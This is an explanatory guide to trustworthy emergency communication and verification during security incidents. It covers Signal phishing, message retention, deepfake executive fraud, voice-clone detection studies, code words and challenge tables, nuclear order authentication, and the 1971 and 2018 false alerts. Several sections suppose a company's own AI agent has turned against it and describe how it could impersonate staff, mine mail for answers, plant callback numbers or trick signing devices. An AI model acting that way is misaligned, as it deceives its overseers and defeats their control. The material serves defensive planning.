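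An attacker can also add a device to the conversation. Signal lets people use one account on several devices, and the owner adds each one by scanning a QR code. *Signals of Trouble* (Black, 2025), a Google report, describes growing efforts by several groups aligned with the Russian state to get into Signal accounts. According to CyberScoop, their most common method was to trick Ukrainian soldiers and officials into scanning a code that linked the attacker's device to the victim's account. Some attackers altered genuine group invitations.

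FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), a public notice from March, reports that such a campaign had got into thousands of accounts worldwide without breaking any app's encryption. The attackers pose as the app's support service. They either link their own device to the victim's account or persuade the victim to hand over a PIN and a login code, which lets them take over the account. Victims who lose the account know something is wrong, but those with an extra linked device can go on using the app as usual while the attacker reads everything that arrives.

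The attacker can also send messages from the account. For an emergency order this is the more serious danger, because the message comes from a number that the recipient saved long ago. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing* reports that the Dutch intelligence services warned in the same month that the phishing had caught some Dutch government employees.

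By June the attackers were also asking for the key that unlocks an account's backup. Anyone with that key can read old messages, including group messages. According to the FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026), the key stays valid even if the victim opens a new account with the same phone number. The victim has to generate a new key, but this does not retrieve a backup the attacker has already downloaded.

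These tricks are more likely to work during a security incident, when people are joining new groups, scanning codes and expecting security warnings. A message about "suspicious activity on your device" seems less strange than usual. A team that creates its accounts and groups in advance can adopt a rule that nobody scans a code or gives out a PIN during an incident.

The FBI and CISA recommend checking a group's member list for duplicate or fake accounts and verifying any suspected ones outside the app. This will not expose a linked device, because the device belongs to a real member's account. When the head of security reads out the participant list, she should also ask everyone to open the list of linked devices on their own phone and remove any they don't recognise. They should also remove any work laptop they linked themselves, because an intruder on the company's network may be reading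 its screen.

A replacement channel can leak information without being attacked. In March 2025, senior US officials were talking in a Signal group to which one of them had added a journalist, apparently by mistake. Encryption didn't keep the messages from him because, as a member of the group, he received them securely like everyone else. Checking the member list could have revealed the error, but only if someone had asked who each person was and why they were there.

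### Disappearing messages and the duty to keep records

Signal and similar apps can delete messages automatically after a set time. This limits the damage if someone later gets into an account or takes a phone. It also destroys the record of who gave an order, when they gave it and what they knew, which investigators and courts may want.

In US federal courts, an organisation that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic messages. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can act if messages are permanently lost because it failed to take those steps. If the organisation meant to deprive the other side of the messages, the judge may tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to the organisation, or may decide the case against it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have told companies they investigate that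 the duty covers disappearing messages. A serious breach often leads to lawsuits, so the duty may begin about when the team moves to its backup app.

The government's security advice took time to address record-keeping. In its December 2024 guidance, CISA said disappearing messages "can enhance privacy" but did not discuss records. CISA called the guidance "applicable to all audiences", and the law firm Cooley (2025) drew its readers' attention to it. The March 2026 notice from the FBI and CISA still recommends automatic deletion, but tells people with employer-issued devices to check first that the law and their employer's retention policy allow it.

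One way round the conflict is to use an app that sends a copy of each message to an archive. TeleMessage sold altered versions of Signal, WhatsApp, Telegram and WeChat that did this. According to Gizmodo, the copies helped federal employees comply with retention laws. The company became widely known in spring 2025, when a press photograph showed Mike Waltz, President Trump's national security adviser, using its version of Signal in a cabinet meeting. Within days a hacker stole customers' data, including the contents of some messages, and claimed that the break-in took 15 to 20 minutes.

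In *The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked*, the journalist Micah Lee found that the chats were not end-to-end encrypted between the altered app and the archive. The hacker did not get the messages of Waltz or other cabinet members, but other parts of the government were exposed. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that some of the data related to Customs and Border Protection.

An executive at Smarsh, TeleMessage's parent company, told the New York Times that nobody decrypted messages while collecting or archiving them. In *Despite misleading marketing*, Lee analysed the app's code and concluded that TeleMessage could read its customers' chats. The stolen data supports that conclusion. A group called DDoSecrets later released 410 gigabytes of it, including some messages in plain text, as Lee describes in *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from TeleMessage's archive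 server*.

An archive receives every message from every group, as a member of all of them would, but it does not have to be a live service run by another company. When an incident begins, the head of security could switch off automatic deletion and have one person copy the conversation to an encrypted offline drive at each change of shift. With a lawyer's agreement, the team could then delete the messages from its phones. Someone who stole a phone would get at most one shift's messages, and a court could still obtain the rest. The team should settle this with the lawyer beforehand, because it will probably forget to switch off automatic deletion during an incident.

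### What an adversary would have to control

Each fallback depends on different equipment and people. In the table, a separate tenant is an organisation's second, independent account with a messaging provider. This account has its own users and administrators.

| Fallback | What an adversary needs in order to listen | A way back to the suspect systems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary call or text on personal phones | Either person's carrier, or one of the phones | Company software on the phone |
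| Encrypted app on personal phones | One member's phone or account | A linked work laptop |
| Encrypted app on reserved phones | One member's reserved phone or account | Phones that the company's software manages |
| Separate messaging tenant | One user or administrator, or often the provider | Password resets through work email |
| Satellite phone | The satellite operator's systems, or a handset | Calls to an ordinary phone |
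| Two-way radio without encryption | A receiver within range | Links that carry the signal over the company network |

A reserved phone, kept only for emergencies, has less on it than a personal phone, and few people know its number, so an attacker has fewer chances to send it a malicious link. But a phone left in a drawer for a year misses updates and may have a flat battery. Somebody has to charge and update it regularly. Its unfamiliar number also makes its owner harder to recognise, so the printed card should list the reserved numbers as well as the everyday ones.

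Of these channels, a separate tenant makes record-keeping easiest, because an administrator can usually keep everyone's messages in one place. But that also means an intruder who takes over the administrator's account may be able to read them all. The administrator should therefore run the tenant with an account and password that aren't used on the company's main system. If the same provider runs the tenant and the company's everyday chat, the tenant protects against an intruder who has broken into the company's login system, but not against one who has broken into the provider.

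Satellite phones avoid the local carrier only if both people have one. If the head of security calls an engineer's mobile from a satellite phone, the last part of the call runs over the engineer's carrier, where an intruder could hear it. Satellite phones also generally need a clear view of the sky, which a machine room does not have.

Anyone nearby with the right equipment can listen to an unencrypted radio channel or speak on it. It would be a poor way to discuss the intruder's footholds but could be a good way to order a shutdown, particularly if the sender authenticates the order by reading out the next letter pair from a printed list. An adversary on another continent who controls the company's entire network still cannot hear or transmit on a radio that has no connection to that network.

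### AI features that copy the conversation

A phone can send a conversation back to a suspect system through features that people forget are on. Some phones and apps can transcribe calls or summarise incoming messages. A feature that works entirely on the phone can keep the text there, but one that uses a remote server or saves its notes to a work account creates a copy outside the encrypted conversation.

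This is particularly awkward for an organisation that suspects its own AI system. Suppose an engineer joins the emergency call on a personal phone, and an assistant on the phone saves a transcript to the company's shared notes. An AI agent with access to those notes could then read the team's plans for dealing with it. The summary feature might even run on the suspected model, which would then receive the team's messages directly.

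One participant's settings can expose everyone on a group call, because a transcript includes what every speaker said. The head of security can switch off transcription features when she sets up the reserved phones. On personal phones, she has to ask each person at the start of the call whether they are off, and she cannot check the answers.

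## Impersonated executives and how to check a voice

When the head of security moves her team to a new channel, she relies on colleagues to recognise each other by face or voice, and criminals can now imitate both. In January 2024 criminals used a video call with fabricated colleagues to persuade an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong to send them about HK$200 million ($25.6 million). Six months later an executive at Ferrari ended a similar attempt by asking the caller about a book.

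### Arup's video call

Gangcuangco's *Deepfake video conference sees criminals escape with HK$200 million* reports that the fraud began with an email about a "confidential transaction", supposedly from Arup's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing. *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam*, from the University of Hong Kong, cites a police statement that he dropped his doubts after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues he knew. Police later said that everyone else on the call was fake. The fraudsters had made the likenesses from publicly available video and audio, Business Insider India reports. On the call they told him to send the money, and he made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts.

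He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office in Britain. About a week passed between the first contact and the start of the company's own investigation (Fortune, 2024). All the money had gone by the time police received a report on 29 January (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

The employee was right to doubt the email. His mistake was to settle that doubt on a call the suspected forger had arranged. The same people had faked the chief financial officer's email, his face on the call and the other faces, so the call could not confirm the email. If the employee had rung the chief financial officer on a number he already had, the quality of the fakes would not have mattered.

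The word "confidential" probably weakened another check, because it gave him a reason not to mention the request to the person at the next desk. He could also have rung head office before any of the 15 transfers, and the check that finally exposed the fraud would have worked just as well before the first one.

Arup says that nobody compromised its internal systems, so the fraudsters seem to have succeeded without access to the company's email. With that access, they could have learned how the chief financial officer writes and which payments the Hong Kong office was expecting.

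### Ferrari's book question

In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages from an account with the name and picture of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Dupré writes in *Ferrari Exec Suspects Call From CEO Is Deepfaked* that the messages did not come from Vigna's usual number. The Drive reports that the sender wanted help with a deal in China that supposedly needed a currency hedge, a transaction that protects against changes in exchange rates.

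The caller imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent, but the executive noticed slight inconsistencies in tone during a follow-up call, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*. The executive apologised, said he needed to identify the caller, and asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up, Fortune (2024) reported, citing Bloomberg.

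The question worked because the executive made it up on the spot and the caller could not look up the answer. Vigna had presumably recommended the book in conversation, or at least somewhere the caller could not read. If he had recommended it by email, an intruder in either man's mailbox could have answered within seconds. An intruder could also have found the answer in an AI assistant's transcript of the conversation, or in the order history of a company account used to buy the book.

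A wrong answer to such a question is good evidence of a forgery, but a forger could already know the right answer or get it from the real person. For example, while the executive waits on the line, an accomplice could text Vigna from the executive's stolen account to ask for the book's title.

The real chief executive might fail the test too. Someone who recommends a lot of books, or who is giving orders at three in the morning, may not remember which one the question is about. In an emergency, this would mean a real order is missed, so the recipient needs another way to check before refusing. The question also works only once, and its answer, *Decalogue of Complexity*, has since appeared in the press.

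### How well people recognise a cloned voice

The Ferrari executive became suspicious partly because of how the voice sounded, but most people cannot count on hearing a difference. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone 220 people's voices from only two recordings of each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both clips were of the same person. The typical listener answered "same" 83% of the time when a real clip was paired with a clone of the same speaker, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices.

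Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They knew that some of the voices were fake and had nothing else to think about, unlike someone who answers the phone during an emergency.

Listeners did better with longer and unscripted speech. In a small follow-up with 30 people, typical accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. This takes little effort, but they tested it only on recordings, and in an emergency a caller can plausibly claim to have no time to talk.

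Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, ran a larger test with a newer cloning system, in which 1,290 listeners compared recordings of 100 public figures. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording of the same person to be one speaker in 59% of responses. They matched two real recordings of the same person in only 69% of responses, so the apparent improvement on the earlier study may not mean that they were better at detecting clones.

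With error rates like these, recognising a voice is almost useless against a clone. If a call is equally likely to come from the real head of security or from a clone, and the listener thinks the voice matches, the chance that it is real rises only from 50% to 54%. Against an ordinary impostor, whom listeners mistook for the real person in 26% of responses, the chance would rise to 73%. Colleagues who have worked together for years would probably do better than these listeners, who could correctly name the speaker in only about a fifth of trials. But they may improve mostly by accepting the real voice more often, which does not help them reject a good clone.

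People also seem to be losing confidence in real voices. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online listening game with clips from 138 speech systems. The players spotted 71.2% of the fakes, about the same share as in a similar game in 2021, but accepted only 64.1% of the real recordings as real, down from 72.7% in the earlier game. The two games used different recordings, which may explain some of the drop. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to detect, and players spotted 61.3% of them. One of the researchers works for Resemble AI, whose products include voice cloning.

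This growing suspicion is mostly healthy when the request is for a payment, but an engineer who has learned to distrust every voice may ignore a real order to power off a cluster. Telling staff to "listen carefully" could therefore make them miss more real orders without stopping many false ones.

Training doesn't help much either. Players in Müller and Choong's game learned the right answer after every clip, but their accuracy rose only from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after the fifteenth. In a laboratory study, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake voices but did not make them better at identifying the fakes. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people who heard the openings of scam calls did worse than chance, though such a small sample shows only that the task was hard.

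### Live video and automatic detectors

In a live fake, either a person sits in front of a camera while software replaces their face, or an AI agent holds the whole conversation through an artificial face and voice. An organisation that suspects its own AI system has more reason to worry about the second form, though people still find it fairly easy to spot.

Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, put 200 paid volunteers on video calls without telling them that the other party was an AI agent. Afterwards, 80.5% said they had realised within ten seconds, and only 1% said they never had. The question revealed that the other party was an AI, so some people may have exaggerated how quickly they noticed. The agents also took an average of 3.8 seconds to reply, compared with about a quarter of a second in ordinary conversation. They used unfamiliar stock faces,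 so the experiment didn't test whether people would accept an imitation of their own manager. Developers are also likely to fix flaws such as delays and stiff faces.

A person behind a swapped face can answer at nearly normal speed. For *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) recorded 108 live sessions with six volunteers, 36 of them genuine and 72 using one of two face-swapping programs. They asked each person to sit still and then to make random gestures, such as turning their head. Software that checked the video for signs of a fake scored 0.88 while people sat still and 0.99 across the gestures, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

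Some gestures were much less useful than others. Fakes from one program were harder to detect when a hand covered part of the face than when the person sat still, possibly because that program has a setting that keeps a hand visible in front of the false face. A tip that exposed older fakes may therefore falsely reassure people about newer ones. The fakes took about half a second to a second longer to complete a gesture, a delay that a person on a poor connection would hardly notice. The full system missed two of the 72 fakes and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions, so a company that used it might shut its real head of security out of an emergency call.

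Audio detectors beat human listeners in some tests and fail badly in others. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time. Researchers often measure detectors by the equal error rate, the error rate when a detector is set to miss fakes as often as it rejects real voices. Guessing gives 50%. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a vendor's paper that summarises other groups' tests, reports rates of 40% to 50% for eleven academic detectors on fakes from social media. In a different test, on audio that circulated in 2024, the best of eight commercial detectors classified 89% of clips correctly. On the video calls with AI agents, the best audio detector had an equal error rate of 23% and the best video detector 33%.

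Ordinary phone calls make detection harder because they cut out the high frequencies. *SENTRY* (2026) describes a detector for live calls with an equal error rate of 1.25% on full-quality audio and 5.05% through a telephone channel, although the two tests used different recordings. At 5.05%, a company that screened 1,000 genuine calls would get about 50 false alarms. Independent evidence on phone calls is still scarce. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), another vendor paper, describes telephone versions of clips prepared by the testing company Podonos, but Podonos had published no results for them at the time.

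An intruder or AI agent that controls the company's video-call software may also be able to control the result of any detector that runs inside it.

### The FBI's advice and its limits

In December 2024 the FBI warned in *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* that criminals generate video for live chats with supposed company executives. It advised families to agree on a secret word. It also told people to look for distorted hands, lag and odd movements, and to hang up and ring a number they had looked up themselves. Ringing a number looked up independently is the most reliable check because it does not depend on noticing flaws in the fake.

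In May 2025 the FBI warned that people had been posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April. Most of the targets were current and former officials and their contacts. The attackers sent a link, supposedly for moving to another messaging service, and used it to get into the victim's accounts. They could then use the victim's contact list to impersonate someone else.

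The FBI's December update, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), traced the impersonations back to 2023. The attackers typically sent a text message and almost immediately asked to move to an encrypted app such as Signal. Some then asked for money, a passport copy or an introduction to someone else. The FBI recommends that anyone who hears from a person they know on a new number or app verify the new details through a channel they have already confirmed.

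The FBI's advice is good for ordinary days, but it causes a problem for the head of security. When she contacts an engineer from a reserved phone and asks him to open a different app, she does what these impostors do. If he follows the advice, he may check with her on the company chat, which is the channel she is trying to leave. An intruder there could reply "yes, that's me" to support a forged order, or "no, ignore it" to stop a real one. The engineer needs a confirmed channel outside the company's systems, such as a number on a printed card, before the incident begins.

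Scammers also pose as staff of the FBI's internet crime complaint centre. In a 2026 update, the FBI described them approaching people who had already been victims of fraud and using AI-generated videos. If someone claiming to be an FBI agent unexpectedly contacts a company that has just reported an intrusion, the company should call back to check, as it would with anyone else.

### What the mail already contains

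Suppose the head of security suspects an AI agent that has had access to the company's mail for years. The agent could know far more about her than the Ferrari caller knew about Vigna. Her mailbox probably contains her date of birth, children's names, holiday bookings and the name of her dog's vet. Her expense claims show where she ate last Tuesday and with whom. The archive shows how she writes when she is in a hurry, which colleagues she calls by a nickname, and who usually questions her decisions.

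If the archive includes voicemails or recorded meetings, it also contains enough of her voice to clone. Barrington and colleagues needed only two recordings of each speaker.

Such a system can answer most personal questions, including many that feel private. If the question is "What did we argue about at the conference?", for example, the answer may be in an email that one person sent afterwards to apologise. The best question concerns a recent conversation in person that nobody wrote down or recorded. It is hard to be sure that no record exists, though, because the other person may have mentioned the conversation in a message to someone else.

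Asking the caller a personal question is useful mainly when people have prepared no better check. It might expose a forger who has no inside information, but a correct answer should not be enough to justify obeying an order to hand over passwords or switch off monitoring.

### Choosing and using a code word

A code word avoids these problems only if it has no connection with the people who use it. Suppose the team draws one word at random from a list of 2,000, and the agent knows the list. If the agent rings all forty engineers and tries a different word on each, it has a 2% chance of guessing the code word. With two random words, the chance falls to 1 in 100,000.

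If the team instead picks a meaningful word, such as an old project name or the restaurant where it celebrates, the agent may narrow the choice to 50 candidates. If the right word is among them, the forty calls have an 80% chance of including it. The engineers can reduce the risk further by treating a single wrong word as an alarm and reporting it at once, so that a forger does not get forty attempts.

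The code word must never enter the company's systems, even briefly. People tend to remember this for email and forget it elsewhere. An office printer may keep a copy of the cards, someone may put the word in a calendar entry, and an AI assistant may transcribe the meeting where the team chose it. The head of security could choose the word with dice and a paper word list, write the cards by hand, and give them out in person with phones and laptops outside the room. Doing this for forty people is tedious but takes only an afternoon.

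The person giving the order should say the code word, and the recipient should never say it first. Otherwise, an agent could call one engineer in the head of security's voice, ask him for the word as a "security check", and use it to deceive the next engineer. An agent could also call the head of security, posing as an engineer who doubts her order, and get the word from her, so she should give it only on calls she makes herself.

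If an executive uses the same code word with all forty engineers, someone who overhears her first call could impersonate her to the other 39. She could avoid this by giving each engineer a different word, or by using a numbered list on which each entry works once, as military radio operators do with printed tables. A drill also uses up a word, so the team has to replace it afterwards.

### Callback, meeting in person and hardware keys

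A callback tests who controls a particular phone number, and even a perfect voice clone does not give a forger that control. The agent could still plant a false number in the company directory or her email signature, or redirect a call on the company's phone system and answer in her voice. The engineer should therefore use a printed number for a phone that does not run through the company's systems.

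| Check | What an AI system that has read the mail could do | What makes the check stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Personal question | Look up the answer | A recent conversation that left no record |
| Code word | Find it in a file, or guess a meaningful one | Random words, kept on paper and used once |
| Callback | Plant a false number, or redirect an office phone | A printed number on an outside carrier |
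| Video call | Imitate a face, a voice and habits of speech | The recipient starts the call, using details from a printed card |
| Meeting in person | Deceive the messenger beforehand | Asking how the messenger received the order |
| Signature from a hardware key | Trick the owner into signing, or swap the public key | A separate signing device and keys exchanged in person |

A video call is a weak check when the caller sets it up, as Arup's employee found. If the engineer starts the call himself, using the contact details on his card, he can learn a little more from video than from an ordinary callback. He may notice, for example, that the executive is in an unfamiliar room or that someone else is telling her what to say.

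Meeting in person rules out an AI-generated voice or face, but it is slow, and it is impossible if the engineer works in another country. In a large company, the engineer and the head of security may never have met. A messenger may pass on a forged order in good faith, so the engineer should ask the messenger whether the head of security gave the order face to face.

A hardware key is a small device that stores the secret number for digital signatures and calculates each signature itself, so the secret never has to leave the device. Reading years of an executive's mail would not help an agent forge a signature. At most, the agent might resend an old signed order, and the engineers would notice the old order number and date.

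The agent would do better to deceive the key's owner. Most hardware keys have no screen, so when the head of security presses the button to approve an order, she relies on her laptop to show her the text she is signing. An agent that controls the laptop could display "power off cluster B" while the key signs "restart cluster B". She should sign on a device that is reserved for this purpose and has never connected to the company's network. The keys that many companies issue for logging in may also need extra setup before they can sign messages.

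Forty engineers can check the same signed order at once, whereas callbacks would have them queueing for one phone. But each engineer needs the executive's public key and a device to check the order on, and the agent must not have been able to change either. If the executive has left her hardware key at home, she will have to use the printed numbers and random words instead.

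## Nuclear orders and the false alerts of 1971 and 2018

The US president carries a printed card of codes for ordering the use of nuclear weapons. He needs it for much the same reason as the head of security needs one, which is that the people who receive his orders may not be able to see him. The system that carries these orders has to let the president authorise an attack in a crisis and also "prevent unauthorized or accidental use", according to a guide by the Congressional Research Service. Its designers therefore have to guard against both missed orders and false ones, on channels that an enemy may hear or jam.

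American public warning systems have also relied on such checks, but false alarms passed all of them in 1971 and 2018.

### From the president's card to the crew

Much of the nuclear procedure is secret, but public accounts agree on the outline. When an attack seems to be under way, the president confers with the Secretary of Defense and military commanders. An aide who stays close to him carries the "football", a briefcase with communication equipment and a book of attack options. If the president decides to use nuclear weapons, he identifies himself with codes from the "biscuit", a card he keeps on him (Brookings, 2020). The codes change periodically (Gronlund, 2018), so a stolen card would not work for long. The order goes to the Pentagon and to STRATCOM, the command that controls US nuclear forces (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

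A command centre then sends the forces an Emergency Action Message, a short coded message in a fixed format. It can be short because planners have already written the attack plans, so the message only has to identify the plan to follow and prove that the order is real. Short messages also suit poor channels such as very low frequency radio, which reaches submarines under water but carries text slowly.

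The crew of a submarine or missile base checks the message against sealed authenticators, which are secret codes kept locked up until needed. Two people must agree that the message is valid. According to Wikipedia's *Nuclear football*, the crew then enters codes into a Permissive Action Link, a lock on the weapon itself. An enemy who hears the message may guess that an attack is coming, but cannot write a valid order without unused codes.

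To get past jamming, the military sends the same message by several routes, including satellites and specially equipped aircraft. The crew needs only one good copy, so an enemy has to block every route to stop the order. The check that a message is genuine has to be equally strict on each route, or a forger would choose the easiest. Crews also need to recognise a second copy as the same order, so that they don't carry it out twice.

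The president's codes prove his identity, but his authority to order a nuclear attack comes from his office. A thief who read out the right code would pass the check but have no right to give the order. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president. A chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's senior military adviser, described his own role as part of the "chain of communication" but not the "chain of command" (Congressional Research Service, 2021). He would help to authenticate a launch order, but his agreement isn't required.

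Members of the armed forces must obey orders that are legal and come from someone entitled to give them. A code can help establish who gave an order, but not whether the order is legal. *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a Federation of American Scientists report on launch authority, treats ambiguity about legality as one of the system's dangers.

The ability to act is also separate. The president cannot fire a missile himself, and the crews who can fire one have no authority to do so until they receive a valid message. Companies often combine all three in one login, so an intruder who steals the head of security's account gets all of them. If only the engineers on site can restart a cluster, the intruder still has to deceive one of them.

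### A challenge table and the odds of guessing

A challenge table needs only paper. Suppose the head of security and one engineer hold identical cards, with letters that a colleague drew at random:

| Line | Challenge | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K D | R M |
| 2 | W P | A J |
| 3 | B T | Q X |
| 4 | H N | F C |

She phones him and orders him to power off cluster B. He takes the first unused line and reads out "line 1, Kilo Delta". She finds the line on her card and answers "Romeo Mike". The reply matches, so he obeys the order and they both cross out line 1. If she had answered anything else, he would have refused the order and reported the call.

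The engineer's challenge also gives her some evidence that he has the card. The Emergency Broadcast System, then the national warning system for American radio and television, used this kind of exchange for calls when its normal lines failed. In the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *EBS Activation & Termination Procedures*, a set of instructions from the mid-1970s, the caller reads out a line number and a challenge word, and the person who picks up answers with the reply word. Each of them has then shown some knowledge of the same secret list.

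A forger without the card has to guess. One guess has a 1 in 676 (26 × 26) chance of matching a two-letter reply and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of matching a six-digit code. For a single-letter reply, as in the army training example described earlier, the chance is 1 in 26.

The differences matter more if the forger can try many people. Suppose an AI agent rings all forty engineers, each of whom has a different card, and guesses once per call. It has a 79% chance of getting at least one single-letter reply right. With two letters the chance falls to about 6%, and with six digits it is 1 in 25,000. These odds assume that the replies are random and that no engineer allows a second guess.

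People have to discard each line after using it, as with a spoken code word. If the engineer used line 1 again, an eavesdropper who had heard it the first time would be certain to answer correctly, instead of having a 1 in 676 chance. Choosing lines at random without crossing them out would only delay the problem. On a card with 20 lines, an eavesdropper who had heard five of them could answer a quarter of all future challenges.

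The engineer should cross out a line as soon as he reads its challenge aloud, even if he gets no answer. Otherwise a forger could ring him, hear "line 1, Kilo Delta" and hang up. The forger could then ring the head of security, pose as the engineer and read her the same challenge. If she answered, the forger could ring the engineer again and give the right reply. Crossing out the line would not help if an accomplice rang her while the engineer waited on the first call. She should therefore answer challenges only on calls she has made herself, the same rule as for a spoken code word.

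### The wrong tape, 20 February 1971

The US government set up the Emergency Broadcast System so that the president could speak to the country during a war. Many stations received the order to activate it by teletype, through the news agencies Associated Press (AP) and United Press International (UPI). A real order had to contain that day's code word, and stations kept the list of words in a sealed red envelope.

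On Saturday 20 February 1971, an operator at the warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado was due to send the weekly test. At 9:33 a.m. Eastern time, he put in the tape for a real emergency instead. The message said the president had directed stations to stop normal broadcasting immediately. Time reported that it contained the authentication code word "hatefulness" twice.

Staff at one Chicago television station opened their red envelope and found two words for the day, "hatefulness" to start an alert and "impish" to end it. In a first-hand account published by the Goethe-Institut, one of them recalls struggling to get the list out with shaking hands. Because the word matched the one in the alert, their instructions were to broadcast a prepared announcement and go off the air so that viewers would switch to the one station in the area allowed to keep broadcasting.

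Scores of stations broadcast the emergency, according to Time. The Connecticut station WTIC checked the alert, found that it was an error and did not switch to emergency programming (WTIC Alumni Site). Some stations ignored the message because it had arrived at the usual time for the test, and others could not find their instructions. By a commonly repeated estimate, only about a fifth of the stations that received the alert followed the procedure completely.

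The stations that ignored the message because of the hour happened to be right, but they would presumably have ignored a real order at that hour too, which is why the episode alarmed broadcasters. Blakemore writes that one station worker told UPI, "They could've been dropping H-bombs on us". WTIC did better because it looked for other evidence before deciding, though its former staff don't explain how.

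The warning centre sent its first cancellation at 9:59, 26 minutes after the alert, but used "hatefulness" again when stations needed "impish". According to Blakemore, employees at the centre couldn't find that word, and six attempts to cancel failed. The centre sent a cancellation with the right word at 10:13, 40 minutes after the alert. Some listeners got an explanation sooner. In North Dakota the wait was 18 minutes, according to Hoffbeck (2020).

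The stations that refused the early cancellations were following a sensible rule. By 9:59, "hatefulness" had been on newsroom teletypes for almost half an hour, and anyone who had seen it could have repeated it. If that word had been enough to cancel, an enemy with access to the line could have ended a genuine alert. The fault was at the warning centre, where staff did not have "impish", the word they needed to send, to hand, even though stations across the country had it in an envelope.

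According to Hoffbeck, investigators told the centre to move the real tape, which had been next to the test tape, to a desk drawer five feet from the transmitter. For most of the next two years, the government also required news agencies to confirm an alert with the White House communications centre rather than rely on the code word alone. This added about a minute.

The instructions from the mid-1970s contain several further safeguards:

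- Before a real alert, the warning centre runs a "check tape" that reminds its own operators to make sure they have the proper message.
- While the alert is going out by teletype, the centre confirms it to AP and UPI over a separate telephone network.
- Every date has one word for starting an alert and a different word for ending it.
- The words for tests are on the outside of the red envelope, so staff can take part in a test without opening it.
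- If the usual networks fail, officials phone a fixed list of people and use the challenge and reply words, which are in a white envelope.

The checklist for stations still had a gap. A station could act on an alert from any one of three sources: the teletype, its broadcasting network or another station's broadcast. But only the teletype and network messages included a word to check. If a forger had deceived one station, others would have heard its broadcast and passed on the false alert.

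### Hawaii's missile alert, 13 January 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was "not a drill". There was no missile. The state's emergency management agency did not send a correction to the same phones until 8:45.

The 2018 false alert in Hawaii began with a drill at a change of shift. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the early findings of an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. The night supervisor had told the day supervisor about the drill only in conversation. The day supervisor thought it was for the outgoing staff, and so was not in position to supervise the day shift when the drill started. The night supervisor phoned the day shift's officers, pretended to be the US military's Pacific Command and played a recording.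 The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it included "this is not a drill", from the script for a real alert.

Three officers heard the recording. The one at the alert terminal wrote in a statement that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". He chose the live alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. He then clicked yes at the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", which also appeared before tests.

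Because the officer refused to speak to the FCC, Wiley was cautious in January about whether the officer had believed the missile was real or had picked the wrong menu item by accident. In its final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, the FCC accepted that he had believed it was real. A clearer menu would prevent accidental selections, but it would not have stopped an officer who meant to send the live alert.

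The agency learned of the mistake almost at once, when the officer's own phone received the alert at 8:08. A minute later, its director told the governor that the alert was false. The agency therefore knew about the mistake for nearly all of the 38 minutes.

| Time | Length | What the agency was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 to 8:12 | 5 min | Discovering the error, telling the governor and Pacific Command, cancelling the alert |
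| 8:12 to 8:27 | 15 min | Contacting county agencies and broadcasters, posting on social media |
| 8:27 to 8:31 | 4 min | Choosing a type of correction and asking for federal advice |
| 8:31 to 8:45 | 14 min | Writing the correction and sending it |

The cancellation at 8:12 stopped further transmissions of the alert, so a phone switched on at 8:20 would not have shown it. But it did not remove the alert from phones that had already received it, and Wiley pointed out that a cancellation does not produce an "all clear". People who had taken shelter had no way of knowing that the agency had cancelled the alert.

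The agency's first public correction was on Facebook and Twitter, 13 minutes after the alert. The governor had a larger audience but could not repeat the correction until 8:24 because he did not know his Twitter password. Many residents rang the agency, and some could not get through because its lines were congested.

The agency had never planned for a false alert, so it had no correction ready and its staff were unsure which type of message to use. They called the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the national system that carries state alerts, but nobody answered the first call. They reached someone at 8:30, and everyone on the call agreed on the message type within 45 seconds.

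Hawaii didn't need FEMA's permission to correct the alert. Its staff told the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general that they knew this but thought it prudent to ask because the original alert had been so serious (DHS OIG's *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018)). Asking for advice took only a few minutes of the delay, while writing and sending the correction took 14. Wiley doesn't explain why, but DHS OIG quotes an email in which an official mentions working remotely and having to build a template for the message first.

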